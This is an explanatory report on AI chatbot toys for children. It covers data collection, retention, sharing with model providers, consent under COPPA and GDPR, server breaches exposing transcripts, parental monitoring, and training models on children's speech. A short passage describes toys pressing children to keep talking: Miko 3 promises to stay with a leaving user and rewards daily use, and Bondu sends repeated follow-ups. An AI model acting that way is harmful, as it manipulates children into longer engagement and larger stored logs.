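The toys also misheard what people said to them. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. Miko 3 shows what it has heard on its screen, so a child who can read might notice the error, but a plush bear has no screen. If the bear's software saved a mistake like this, the child's log would record an interest in a violent game that the child had never mentioned. Common Sense Media warns that speech recognition may work less well for children with accents, disabilities or developing speech, so their logs may contain more of these errors.

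Some toys also encourage children to keep talking, which can lengthen the conversation log the company stores, even though it adds no new type of data. When a researcher told Miko 3 that she was leaving, it once answered that it would stay with her as long as she wanted. Miko 3 also awards "gems" for daily use. Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester with an account for a six-year-old ignored it.

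### What the companies keep and who receives it

The table combines the makers' statements with the test results. The lists of recipients for Grok and Miko 3 come from policies that Murray and colleagues read in autumn 2025.

| Product | How recording starts | What the maker says it keeps | Who else may receive data | What testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | A shake or the power button starts a listening session | Transcripts for 90 days; no audio after transcription | OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Azure Cognitive Services, Kids Web Services | Joined nearby conversations |
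| Miko 3 | Wake word | Transcripts "without Personal Data"; no audio after transcription; biometric data for up to three years (2025 policy) | Unnamed game developers, service providers, business partners, affiliates and advertising partners | Reported 19 minutes of use after more than an hour |
| Bondu | Testers do not specify | No audio after transcription | An outside transcription service | Required card details before use |
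| FoloToy's Kumma | Holding down a button in the paw | Testers found no statement | OpenAI by default, or another model provider the user selects | Talked without asking for a parent's consent |

Curio names the companies involved, so a parent can look up each one. Miko's 2025 policy listed only categories, which no longer meets COPPA's requirements for an online notice. Miko said it may share "some information" with these groups, which include "advertising partners." That could mean a parent's email address or much more, so it does not show that advertisers receive conversations.

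Murray and colleagues found that Miko's 2025 policy sets a three-year retention period for biometric data and says Miko may collect information about a user's "emotional states". Miko told critics that facial data stay on the device, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). If so, the robot itself may store a face template for up to three years, and a family would need to erase the robot before selling it or giving it away.

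Curio has given different accounts of why it keeps transcripts. According to a column in the Oman Observer, the company says it sends each conversation to the guardian's phone and does not retain it for other purposes. But Curio also keeps transcripts for its own quality and safety checks.

Murray and colleagues could not find any terms explaining what FoloToy's Kumma collects, how long the company keeps it or who receives it. FoloToy claims its "parent dashboard" lets parents monitor their child's experience, but the testers found it gave no information about the child's use. Parents could enter facts about a child through the website, but Kumma did not appear to use them, and it is unclear whether FoloToy discarded or kept them.

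Kumma's owner can also change the model provider through a web page. The testers used it to switch the bear from its default OpenAI model to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Switching sends the child's words to a different company, with its own retention period, and perhaps to a different country, though a parent who switches is probably thinking about the quality of the answers.

A model provider may not know that a toy uses its model. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, whose AI bunny US PIRG Education Fund tested. According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI had seen no activity from Alilo's domain on its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models, and was investigating whether the toy used the API. The toy could still be using an OpenAI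 model, because a toy company can buy access through an intermediary. The provider then sees only the intermediary's requests and may have no reason to treat them as coming from a child.

OpenAI also said that companies using its technology in products for children must comply with COPPA where it applies and obtain parental consent. This makes the toy maker responsible for asking parents, and OpenAI would struggle to enforce the requirement against a company it cannot identify.

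Senators sent Curio questions on 16 December 2025 and wrote again on 11 February 2026 to ask for clarification and more information (U.S. Senate, 2026). They were concerned that AI toys might let companies collect, keep and make money from families' sensitive data.

### Consent, refusal and age labels

Murray and colleagues could talk to Kumma, FoloToy's talking bear, both straight out of the box and after configuring it on the website. FoloToy did not ask for consent in either case. If a seven-year-old in the United States told the bear her name and school, those details would go to at least one outside company before her parents received any notice. COPPA's audio file exception would probably not help FoloToy.

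Setting up Kumma carried a second risk because the testers had to connect through the bear's own unsecured wireless hotspot. Windows warned them that others might see what they sent. Murray and colleagues thought someone could in theory connect to the toy or see the data it collected, but they did not report anyone doing so.

Parents had to enter card details to start a free subscription trial before Bondu's toy would work, according to Common Sense Media. Without the direct notice COPPA requires, though, entering a card number shows only that someone wanted the trial, not that a parent consented to data collection.

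A parent who refuses to let a company process the child's speech cannot expect the toy to converse. Common Sense Media found that toys need significant data collection to function even at their strictest privacy settings. Miko 3 might still be of some use because it has many games and videos that do not use its chatbot, but a plush toy whose only special feature is conversation would become an ordinary plush toy. COPPA bars companies from excluding a child whose parent refuses *optional* sharing, but it does not require them to build a version that converses without processing the child's speech.

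Some sellers give conflicting signals about whether a product is for children. Many of the Amazon listings the coalition examined promoted toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. Common Sense Media found cuddly toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising featured children aged three to eight. Such a label is unlikely to exempt a toy from COPPA.

The listings also suggest new kinds of collection. Some advertised toys that could copy a relative's voice or track a child's emotional growth. Copying a voice requires a recording of the relative, and tracking emotional growth requires the company to draw conclusions from what the child says and store them. These are sellers' claims, and the toys may do less than advertised.

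More than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. Amazon replied that it requires third-party sellers' products to comply with the law. By early December, consumer advocates were urging states to ban AI toys, citing privacy risks and unsafe conversations, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

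### The app on the parent's phone

Most of these toys come with an app, which can collect data separately from the toy. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported a warning that such apps track users and collect personal data, and that smart toys might have more permissions than they should.

A permission is the phone's approval for an app to use something protected, such as its location, camera, microphone or contacts. An app that pairs a toy with a phone may have a good reason to look for nearby devices, but it seldom needs a family's contacts. Tracking usually relies on code that an analytics or advertising company supplies and a developer adds to the app. This code can report when someone opens the app, on which phone, and what they tap.

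Researchers can list the permissions a toy's app requests and search its code for known trackers without talking to the toy. This is quick enough to cover dozens of apps, but it only shows what an app could collect. An app may request location access and never use it, or contain tracking code that the developer has switched off. To prove that an app collects data, researchers have to run it and inspect what it sends.

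The phone normally belongs to a parent, so much of the data an app tracks is about an adult. But an advertising company that learns that a phone runs an app for a toy bear every evening can infer that a young child lives in the household, even if it never receives a word the child has said.

Apps can also show parents inaccurate or incomplete data. The Miko app's figure of 19 minutes came from a week in which testers had used the robot for more than an hour. Murray and colleagues found Curio's transcripts reasonably accurate, but Common Sense Media, which tested a different Curio toy and Bondu, found that transcripts shown to parents left out words without explanation. It does not specify which of the two products omitted words, or whether the companies' own copies were complete. If they were, a parent could see an edited transcript while the company kept the full conversation.

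### Conversations left open to strangers

In January 2026, WIRED reported that security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had found conversation logs from Bondu's toys open to outsiders. Bondu ran a website where parents could read their children's conversations and staff could monitor the toys. The site checked that visitors had signed in with a Google account, but not that they were allowed to see the data. The researchers could see children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, and transcripts and summaries of conversations.

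Bondu confirmed to the researchers that more than 50,000 transcripts had been accessible, covering nearly every conversation between children and their toys except those that parents or staff had deleted. The company took the site down within minutes of hearing from them and restored it the next day with proper access checks. It said it had found no evidence that anyone else had seen the data.

Bondu's promise to delete audio would not have protected these children, because everything revealing was in the transcripts. If Bondu had erased each transcript after 30 days, the researchers could have opened only the last month's conversations.

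In February, NBC News reported that staff of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had found thousands of spoken replies from Miko's toy in a database that was open to the public. Some of the replies contained children's names. Miko denied that any user data had leaked.

Whether that denial is accurate depends on what counts as user data. The files held the toy's voice rather than a child's, so Miko could have deleted every recording of a child and still had this problem. But a reply can repeat what the child said. If a bear tells a girl by name that it hopes she and her friend have made up, a stranger who hears the reply learns her name and that she had a quarrel. Retention policies that mention only children's recordings and transcripts do not cover the toy's replies.

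The largest exposure became public in October 2026. The Verge found that a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations from robots made by Energize Lab, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The access appeared to cover every robot in active use. The exposed conversations and personal data included children's, and Azdoufal also changed the personality of the company's Eiliko robot remotely, according to Boero's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (2026).

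That works out at about 190 conversations per robot, enough to show a household's routine, its members' names and what a child worries about. Remote control adds a different danger, because someone who can change a robot's personality could make it ask the child for more than a stolen log would reveal.

These flaws were on the companies' servers. Only someone nearby could exploit the Cayla doll's Bluetooth flaw, but a server flaw can expose every customer's conversations at once, to someone anywhere. This can happen even if the toy itself meets every security standard for radio equipment.

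The three cases do not show how common such failures are. Researchers tend to publish when they find something, and nobody has counted the companies they checked and found secure. Companies may also fix flaws without announcing them. A company's statement that it found no sign of anyone else getting in is only as reliable as its access records, which outsiders rarely see.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

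Reading a privacy policy is the easiest way to investigate a toy. It shows what the company has promised, and regulators can hold the company to that promise. It can also reveal gaps, such as the lack of a retention period in FoloToy's policy. But a policy cannot show whether the company does what it promised, and a comparison of policies goes out of date whenever a company rewrites one.

Product testing shows how a toy behaves in use. Testers had to use the toys to learn that Grok joined other people's conversations and that Ropet took photographs in Minor Mode. A tester can also check a toy's memory by telling it an invented fact, such as the name of a nonexistent pet, then deleting the log and asking about the pet a week later. If the toy repeats the fact, the deletion failed, but if it doesn't, the company may have either erased the fact or kept it and stopped giving it to the model.

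Traffic capture gives a partial view of what a toy sends over the internet. The researcher connects the toy to a router that records when it sends data, to which internet address and how much. This can reveal a toy that transmits before a parent has agreed to anything, or that keeps uploading while nobody is speaking to it.

Encryption hides the content of a toy's messages but not the amount of data sent. Ten seconds of compressed speech takes up roughly 30 kilobytes, and the transcript a few hundred bytes at most. An afternoon of traffic measurement could therefore indicate whether a toy uploads recordings or only text. Researchers can sometimes also decrypt a phone app's messages by making the phone trust their own equipment, but toys seldom allow this.

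Even a complete traffic capture tracks data only as far as the first server. If the girl's bear sends her question to its maker, and the maker forwards it to a speech-recognition service and a model provider, the researcher sees only the connection to the maker, because the forwarded data travels between data centres and doesn't pass through the family's router. The researcher also can't see whether a company copies the transcript to a back-up, lets an employee read it, or adds it to the data for training a model.

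Outsiders can learn some of what these products collect and keep when security fails, as it did at Bondu, or when an authority demands records. The FTC demanded records from Amazon before the US government accused the company of keeping Alexa transcripts that parents thought they had deleted.

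## Can families understand and control what is kept?

COPPA and the GDPR rely heavily on parents knowing what a device records and being able to have it deleted. Studies of families suggest that many parents agree without reading and never find the settings, and that young children often don't realise a toy is recording them. Better information would not solve two other problems. One family's consent doesn't cover a visiting friend, and a parent who reads the transcripts may invade an older child's privacy.

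### What parents notice and change

*Toys that Listen* (McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews held in August 2016 with nine parents in the Seattle area, each with a child aged 6 to 10. The families tried Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a talking dinosaur. To set up Hello Barbie, each parent received an email with a large orange button that read "I give permission". Clicking it let the child play with the doll and let ToyTalk, which made the doll's software, record the child. All nine parents clicked it, and none remarked on the wording.

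Most of these parents had privacy concerns, and one mother said she would switch off the recording if she could. She later tried a "Revoke Permission" button in her account, and within a minute the doll stopped working. She also said she would never have time to listen to all the recordings, which weakens the argument for keeping them for long so that parents can review them. The researchers acknowledge that parents may click faster in a study than at home.

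*Towards Usable Parental Control for Voice Assistants* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 140 parents who owned Amazon Echo devices. Half used the parental controls, and 35% did not use them because they didn't know about them. Yet 90% felt that Amazon's children's service gave them enough control, and 43% did not think Alexa could leak private information. The survey's detailed questions covered adding content, filtering explicit music and restricting web access, so the parents may have been judging their control over what a child hears rather than what Amazon stores. That year, the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely by default.

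Two 2018 studies of children's mobile apps give different impressions of how often parents check privacy settings. *Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks* found that 93% of parents were concerned about apps accessing a child's location, but fewer than 20% checked permissions regularly or when installing an app. *What privacy concerns do parents have about children's mobile apps* found that 72% had heard of permission settings and three in five checked them at least "from time to time", which is more encouraging but a looser standard.

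A phone can show its settings on a screen, but a connected toy may have a small or limited interface, or none. Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner, described this as one of the biggest obstacles to consent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Connected Toys Are Raising Complicated New Privacy Questions*.

### What children think a toy hears

McReynolds and colleagues also asked the nine children what they thought the toys could do. Six didn't think their parents could hear what they told a toy unless the parents were nearby. Two children, aged six and seven, would tell a toy a secret even though they believed it remembered what they said. When the six-year-old's mother explained that everything he told Barbie would end up on the computer, he answered, "That's pretty scary."

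Older children are more cautious. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools and interviewed 28 aged 6 to 11 in small groups. In the survey, 82% said they didn't tell their smart speaker secrets, and 71% said they would be upset if strangers could listen to everything they said to it. Only 34% said they would mind people at home listening. Most of the children interviewed, however, objected to their families hearing them, especially siblings who might tease them about their song choices.

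Their caution often rested on mistaken ideas. Some thought that a person at a computer typed Alexa's answers, or that a secret would spread from one Alexa to the next until the whole world knew it. Others trusted Alexa more than they trusted their friends. "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not," one girl explained. None of the children interviewed seemed aware that the outside companies behind Alexa's add-on "skills" might already hold some of their data. Neither school was in a deprived area, and children elsewhere may know less about these devices.

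A child may also be unable to stop a toy from listening. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* describes two sessions in October 2025 in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Curio's toys. The command to end a conversation was "go to sleep", but one boy said "go to bed" and the toy kept talking. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Another child shook her toy and asked whether it was awake, because it gave no sign. The microphone may still be on when a child thinks she has ended the conversation.

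### Which young people protect themselves?

*Privacy by Voice* (Campbell and Shrestha, 2026) examines how young people who use privacy controls differ from those who don't. The study surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who had used a voice assistant in the previous month. All were too old for COPPA, and many were adults, so the results can't be applied directly to young children.

Participants rated 20 statements from 1 to 5, four for each of five factors: the privacy risks they saw, the benefits they saw, how transparent and trustworthy they found the companies, their confidence in managing their own privacy, and their protective behaviour, such as deleting voice history or refusing a feature. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions together. One predicts confidence from risks, benefits and transparency, and another predicts behaviour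 from those three factors and confidence.

A factor can therefore be linked to protective behaviour directly or through confidence. The strength of the indirect link is the factor's link to confidence multiplied by the link between confidence and behaviour. For transparency, this is 0.434 × 0.373, or 0.162. The figures are in standard deviations, so someone one standard deviation more confident scored 0.373 standard deviations higher on protective behaviour, other factors being equal.

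| Factor | Direct link to protective behaviour | Link through confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in managing privacy | 0.373 | | 0.373 |
| Perceived risk | 0.343 | 0.007 (not significant) | 0.350 |
| Transparency and trust | 0.010 (not significant) | 0.162 | 0.172 |
| Perceived benefits | −0.130 | 0.045 | −0.085 |

Campbell and Shrestha emphasise that confidence was the strongest predictor, but perceived risk was almost as strong. Their more useful finding is that worried people were no more confident than others. Frightening families about a talking toy might therefore make them want to act without helping them learn how to delete its data.

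The model explains 24.2% of the variation in behaviour, so most of it has other causes. A survey taken at one time can't show that confidence leads to action, since successfully deleting a voice history could make someone more confident. The transparency measure combines knowing what a company collects with trusting the company. These could have opposite effects, because a person who trusts a company has less reason to delete anything, which may be why the measure's direct link to behaviour is close to zero.

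The researchers recommend putting all privacy controls in one place and letting users verify that data has been deleted. They also recommend deleting voice history after 30 days by default, the only one of the three changes that would help a family that never opens the settings.

### The visiting friend

Suppose the girl's friend comes to play and tells the bear that her parents are getting divorced. Under COPPA, only the friend's own parents can consent to the recording or have it deleted, and they may never learn that it exists. If they ask the company to delete it, the company must find their child's words in a log stored under another family's account.

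A visiting friend whose speech a toy records has her own rights under the GDPR, whoever owns the toy. But the company does not have to collect extra data just to identify her, so her mother might have to supply the date and time of the visit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants companies to limit their use of unregistered people's speech, but does not say how a toy without voiceprints should tell two seven-year-olds apart in the same log.

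One option is a guest button on the bear, though someone would have to remember to press it. While the button was on, the bear would answer questions, delete each recording at once and save no transcript. This would also bring the handling of a guest's recordings closer to meeting COPPA's audio file exception, although the other difficulties with that exception would remain.

A brother who lives in the house is an easier case because the same mother can consent for him, if the company's notice and setup cover more than one child. A half-brother who visits at weekends, and whose parents live elsewhere, is in the same position as the friend.

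### Whoever controls the account

Parents largely determine how a household uses a smart speaker, and how trusting they are in general affects that use, according to *The Google family home*, a study of Dutch families. The settings that the account holder chooses also apply to children in the house.

This becomes a problem when adults disagree. Suppose the girl's parents are separated, and her father buys the bear and opens the account. She takes the bear with her between their homes. Her father can read what she says at her mother's, and perhaps what her mother says in the background. Her mother has no password, so she can't read or delete the log.

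COPPA requires consent from a parent but has no procedure for two parents who disagree. If the father holds the account, the mother can still ask the company directly to review or delete her daughter's data, but it is unclear whether the company should comply if he objects. Under the GDPR, that depends on who holds parental responsibility, which national family law decides. Unlike COPPA, the GDPR also gives the mother rights over recordings of her own voice. Neither law does much to stop the father from reading the log. The GDPR exempts what individuals do in purely personal or household life, though it still covers the company that stores the log and shows it to him.

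The account holder need not be a parent. In the sessions with Curio's toys, the researchers collected the children's conversations from the company's app, with written consent from the parents and the children's own agreement. A babysitter or an older cousin with the password could read the same logs without that consent or agreement.

### The child who wants privacy from a parent

A parent can use a transcript to find out that a toy has given dangerous advice, correct a mistake in the child's profile, or decide what to delete. One mother told McReynolds and colleagues that recordings could help her if her daughter were going through something difficult, though she would rather hear about it from her daughter.

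*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports interviews with 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. The researchers showed them up to 12 invented exchanges with a text chatbot, including one in which a child asks how to start a small fire without getting caught. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying exchanges, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for transcripts, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts. Only a few raised the child's privacy unprompted, and some said safety should override it. Most of the examples were alarming, which may have increased the demand for monitoring. The researchers did not interview any children.

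Children see it differently. In the sessions with Curio's toys, some completed a comic in which a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, and a girl wanted it to apologise and decided to tell it no more secrets. Many of the Scottish children said they would use a speaker less, or only for impersonal things, if relatives could hear their conversations. Children who know that a parent reads everything may therefore stop saying the things the parent most needs to hear.

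COPPA favours the parent over the child, who has no right to object, or even to be told, when a parent reviews what a company has collected. But the law does not require companies to provide a live dashboard or to keep conversations so that parents can read them later. If a company has properly deleted a log, the parent cannot review it.

Under the GDPR, the right to access a child's data belongs to the child, but a parental dashboard bypasses it by showing the parent everything without a request. The regulation has no specific rule on how much a dashboard may reveal about a 12-year-old who understands her rights and objects. The UK Children's Code requires an obvious sign to the child when a parent is monitoring, and California's new design code will too, but the sign does not let the child refuse the monitoring.

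The researchers who interviewed the 24 parents propose making privacy the default. A chatbot would alert a parent to a serious concern and suggest a conversation with the child. The parent could then get fuller access for a stated purpose and a limited time, with the child's knowledge. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement with families. It also assumes that the parent is not a danger to the child. If a child tells her bear that her father hits her, an alert to the father's phone could put her at greater risk.

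### Processing speech on the toy, or keeping nothing

Many parents want to monitor their child while keeping what the child says private from outsiders. McReynolds and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict, because software has to record and process a child's speech to alert parents when the child mentions a particular topic. They suggest processing speech on the toy where possible and deleting recordings after a fixed time, such as seven days.

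An alert doesn't require permanent storage, though. Software can check each sentence as it arrives, keep the few it flags and discard the rest. The software doesn't have to run on a company's server either. The table compares four designs for the bear.

| Design | Conversation and memory | Safety monitoring | Parental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers answer and store a log | Largest models; remembers earlier talks | Company can send alerts and investigate failures | Full log from anywhere |
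| Servers answer, then delete everything | Largest models; forgets after each talk | Software checks replies as they happen; no later investigation | Alerts only |
| Toy answers and stores a log | Smaller model; remembers earlier talks | Checks run on the toy; company doesn't see failures | Log on the toy or a paired phone |
| Toy answers and keeps nothing | Smaller model; forgets after each talk | Checks run on the toy; no later investigation | Alerts only |

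Processing speech on the toy itself offers the best protection against leaks from a company's servers. The researchers who opened more than 50,000 of Bondu's transcripts could not have done so if each transcript had been stored only on the child's toy. On-device processing also removes the need to trust a chain of suppliers. COPPA may not apply to speech that never leaves the device.

The main drawback of running the model on the toy is weaker conversation. In the Seattle study, children were most engaged when they could ask their own questions. Dino could try to answer these because it sent them over the internet to IBM's Watson system. Small models have improved greatly since then, but one that fits in a plush toy still has to share a limited battery and processor with the speech software, and is likely to hold less knowledge than a model in a data centre. A safety filter on the toy would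 also be smaller, and the company would have to send updates to correct it. Anyone who found the toy or bought it second-hand might be able to read its log, so the log would need to be encrypted and easy to erase.

As a compromise, the toy could transcribe speech itself, filter out names and places, and send only the remaining text. The girl's voice would then stay at home, but the filter would be as fallible as one on a server.

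If the company keeps nothing, it protects the friend, the older child and the mother without the password. But if the bear told the girl to do something dangerous, her parents would have only a seven-year-old's account of it, and the company could not find out what went wrong. Saving only the flagged sentences helps, but they may be hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. One of the 24 parents wanted the full exchange because it would show "where my child is coming from and what they're thinking".

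### How researchers ask families

Scientists who study how young children learn to speak record far more of family life than a toy does. In some studies, a child under three wears a recorder all day, and one common device, LENA, can store up to 24 hours of audio. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers get consent for these recordings.

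Researchers explain the study's risks and benefits in language that an American pupil of about 11 to 14 could read, and parents can ask questions before deciding. Parents learn who will have access to the recordings, how the researchers will store them and whether they will share them. Parents may pause the recorder at any time and may have all or part of a recording destroyed. Researchers also warn parents in advance that confidentiality has one exception, because researchers must report suspected abuse or neglect to the authorities.

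A toy company could copy much of this. It could write a one-page notice at the same reading level, put a pause switch on the toy and let a parent delete ten minutes of a conversation without losing the rest. It could also explain before the first conversation what its staff will do if a child describes abuse, which COPPA's list of required disclosures does not specifically cover. Talking each family through the decision would be harder for a company with 100,000 customers. Parents in a study also know that recording is the purpose, whereas a family with a toy can easily forget that it is recording.

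The consent procedure that Li and colleagues describe is for the participating family. They don't discuss how to ask a visiting child's parents for consent, although the software that analyses such recordings can label a voice as "other child".

In studies with older children, researchers also ask for the child's own agreement, which neither privacy law requires of a toy maker. The researchers who tested Curio's toys obtained it along with a parent's consent, using materials suited to the child's age. The bear could likewise ask the girl whether it may save a story for her mother to read, and delete the story if she says no.

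## May a child's conversations be used to train a generative model?

Under COPPA, a company can probably train its own model on a child's conversations if it tells a parent, gets consent and deletes the conversations on schedule. It needs the parent's separate consent to let another company train on them. Under the GDPR, a company could try to rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, but its case would be weak when the user is seven. Neither law makes clear what must happen to a trained model after a family has the conversations deleted.

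If a talking bear's software stores "likes dinosaurs" and adds it to later prompts, the company can delete that note. Training instead repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, so that the model gets better at predicting the text in its training data. The model does not keep a child's conversation as a separate record, but traces of it may affect its replies to other customers.

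### Giving conversations to another company

The FTC does not treat disclosing a child's data for AI training as integral to a service, so the maker of a talking bear would need a parent's separate consent before its model provider could train on the child's conversations.

A toy maker might have a financial reason to share a child's conversations if a model provider offers a discount to customers who let it train on their logs. The FTC also treats disclosures for "monetary or other consideration" as not integral to the service, so the discount would be a second reason to ask for the mother's consent.

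Children's advocates warned the FTC about marketing partnerships, including "data clean rooms", shared systems in which companies match their data. The FTC answered that an operator needs separate consent to release a child's information for a purpose that isn't integral to its service, whatever the arrangement is called. Although the FTC was discussing marketing, the same reasoning probably covers a developer that trains a model on a toy maker's logs without copying them to its own systems.

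The rule defines disclosure as the release of personal information "in identifiable form". A toy maker could therefore argue that it may share logs without separate consent once it has removed everything that identifies a child, though that is hard to do with conversations.

### Training the company's own model

If a talking toy's maker uses a child's conversations to train a model itself, it discloses nothing to a third party, so it does not need separate parental consent for disclosure. It still needs the parent's general consent, because COPPA's audio file exception waives consent only when the recording is used solely to answer the child. COPPA does not give the parent a right to refuse the training while keeping the toy.

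The consent rules favour large companies. A company that sells a speaker and develops its model can include training in its general consent request, while a small toy company that uses another company's model has to ask parents for separate consent, which many will refuse.

The retention rule lets an operator keep data to improve its service if it discloses and justifies that purpose, which supports the view that a company may train its own model. Consumer Reports had hoped that the amendments would stop companies from using children's data for "unexpected secondary purposes", such as profiling, but it is hard to describe training as unexpected if the company has announced it.

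Section 312.7 bans making a child give more information than an activity requires, which could limit the collection of training data. Reusing the girl's question about the sky for training involves no extra collection, because the company has to receive the question to answer it. The section would matter if the company designed the bear to gather training data. If the bear asked her to repeat twenty words containing "th", or to describe her bedroom, because the company's model lacked such examples, it would be collecting more than a chat about the sky requires.

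Samuel Levine said of the Alexa case that companies may not keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms", according to the FTC. He was objecting to keeping data forever, and training was the worst excuse for it. A parent could read his remark as a ban on training, but it was not a rule, and it came before the 2025 amendments. The FTC also complained that Amazon had trained on recordings it kept unlawfully, which leaves open whether a company may train on recordings it holds lawfully.

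The bear's maker can therefore probably train on the girl's logs if the notice mentions training and the training copies have a deletion date. A notice that only promises to "improve our services" would be risky, because a parent would not expect that to cover a general-purpose model that the company sells to banks. Licensing such a model to other companies might also release personal information in identifiable form if the model can repeat a child's name and school. The FTC did not discuss that possibility in the 2025 rule.

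COPPA does not restrict training on a 13-year-old's conversations, but in California a chatbot company would find it hard to train a general model on them while staying within SB 1119's limits on data use.

### What chatbot developers told their users

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default, and that four appeared to include children's conversations. These children are mainly teenagers, because most of the chatbots did not accept anyone under 13.

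| Developer | Under-18s' conversations | How long the developer kept conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No separate treatment stated | Some indefinitely |
| Anthropic | No users under 18 allowed | Five years, or 30 days if the user opted out of training |
| Google | Training on ages 13 to 18 only if they opted in | 18 months by default; three years if a human reviewed them |
| Meta | No separate treatment stated | No clear limit |
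| Microsoft | No training on signed-in users under 18 | Not indefinitely, by the study's comparison |
| OpenAI | No separate treatment stated | Some indefinitely |

The evidence for some companies is weaker than the headline figures suggest. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI train on teenagers' conversations because the companies accepted users aged 13 and over and mentioned no exception for teenagers. The study is also inconsistent about Amazon, giving a minimum age of 13 in the text but recording no accounts for teenagers in the comparison table. The text says all six companies keep some data indefinitely, but the table lists only three that do.

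Such findings go out of date quickly. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they opted in; it then began training on them unless consumers opted out. Several other companies changed their policies during the study, so the current settings are a more reliable guide for parents than the table.

An age limit also protects only children who obey it or whom the company detects. The study found that Anthropic did not verify ages when people opened accounts. Under the policy in the table, if a 14-year-old claimed to be 18 and left the training setting on, Anthropic could have stored her conversations until she was 19.

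Two of the companies, Google and Microsoft, stated that they might train on voice data. Only Microsoft's policies described removing names, telephone numbers, addresses and similar details from conversations before training. Google and OpenAI told users that people might read their chats. Google also asked users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see, which is advice a seven-year-old cannot follow.

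Business customers got better terms than consumers. OpenAI, for example, did not train on organisations' data unless they opted in. A toy company that buys access to a model is a business customer, so a girl's questions to a talking bear might have had more protection from training by OpenAI than the same questions typed into ChatGPT on her mother's phone. The toy company could still opt in, or use the questions to train its own model.

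### Legitimate interests and a seven-year-old

In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB favours consent as the legal basis for using people's speech to improve a system. The board was more open to other legal bases in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 after the Irish regulator asked how the GDPR applies to AI models. Under that opinion, a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop a model if the company passes a three-step test.

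First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of such an interest, so the bear's maker would meet this condition.

Second, the training must be necessary. The company has to consider whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data or none. If conversations with paid volunteers, or invented ones, would train the model nearly as well, the company can't easily show that it needs the girl's conversations.

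Third, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the company's interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the person whose data it uses, in particular where that person is a child. The EDPB asks what people could reasonably expect. A seven-year-old does not expect a question to her toy bear to become training material, and her mother may not expect it either if she only skimmed the privacy policy. Safeguards can help the company meet this condition, for instance if it removes identifying details, waits before using the data and lets people opt out before training starts, though the opt-out helps the girl only if her mother hears of it in time.

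The maker would therefore probably fail the third step if it trained on whole conversation logs by default. It would have a stronger case for a narrow purpose that directly benefits children, such as teaching a safety filter to recognise the questions that the bear gave dangerous answers to.

Two other rules further limit when a company can rely on legitimate interests. That basis does not satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR if a log contains health data or other special categories of data. If the EDPB is right that the ePrivacy Directive covers speech sent from a voice device, the company needs consent for training whatever basis it claims under the GDPR.

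Meta's experience gives some idea of what is acceptable in practice. In 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused plans to train on Europeans' posts. When it went ahead in May 2025, it used adults' public posts and their conversations with its AI, and excluded the accounts of users under 18. Excluding minors was Meta's commitment, not a general rule, but a toy company that trained on seven-year-olds' private conversations without consent would be going much further than Meta did.

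### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c in the GDPR would have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. People's rights could still override that interest, "in particular where the data subject is a child", according to the draft quoted by SealMetrics, a web analytics company. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that companies would also have had to minimise the data and honour an unconditional right to object.

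*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argued that the article would remove doubts that had hindered AI development in Europe. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for tying large-scale model development to legitimate interest.

In April 2026 the member states opposed adding an article that would recognise legitimate interest as a basis for using personal data in AI, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. A draft of 21 May restored language on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). In September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this recognition appeared only in a recital, the explanatory text that precedes a law's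 articles. On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It puts the recognition back into an article, now numbered 88bis.

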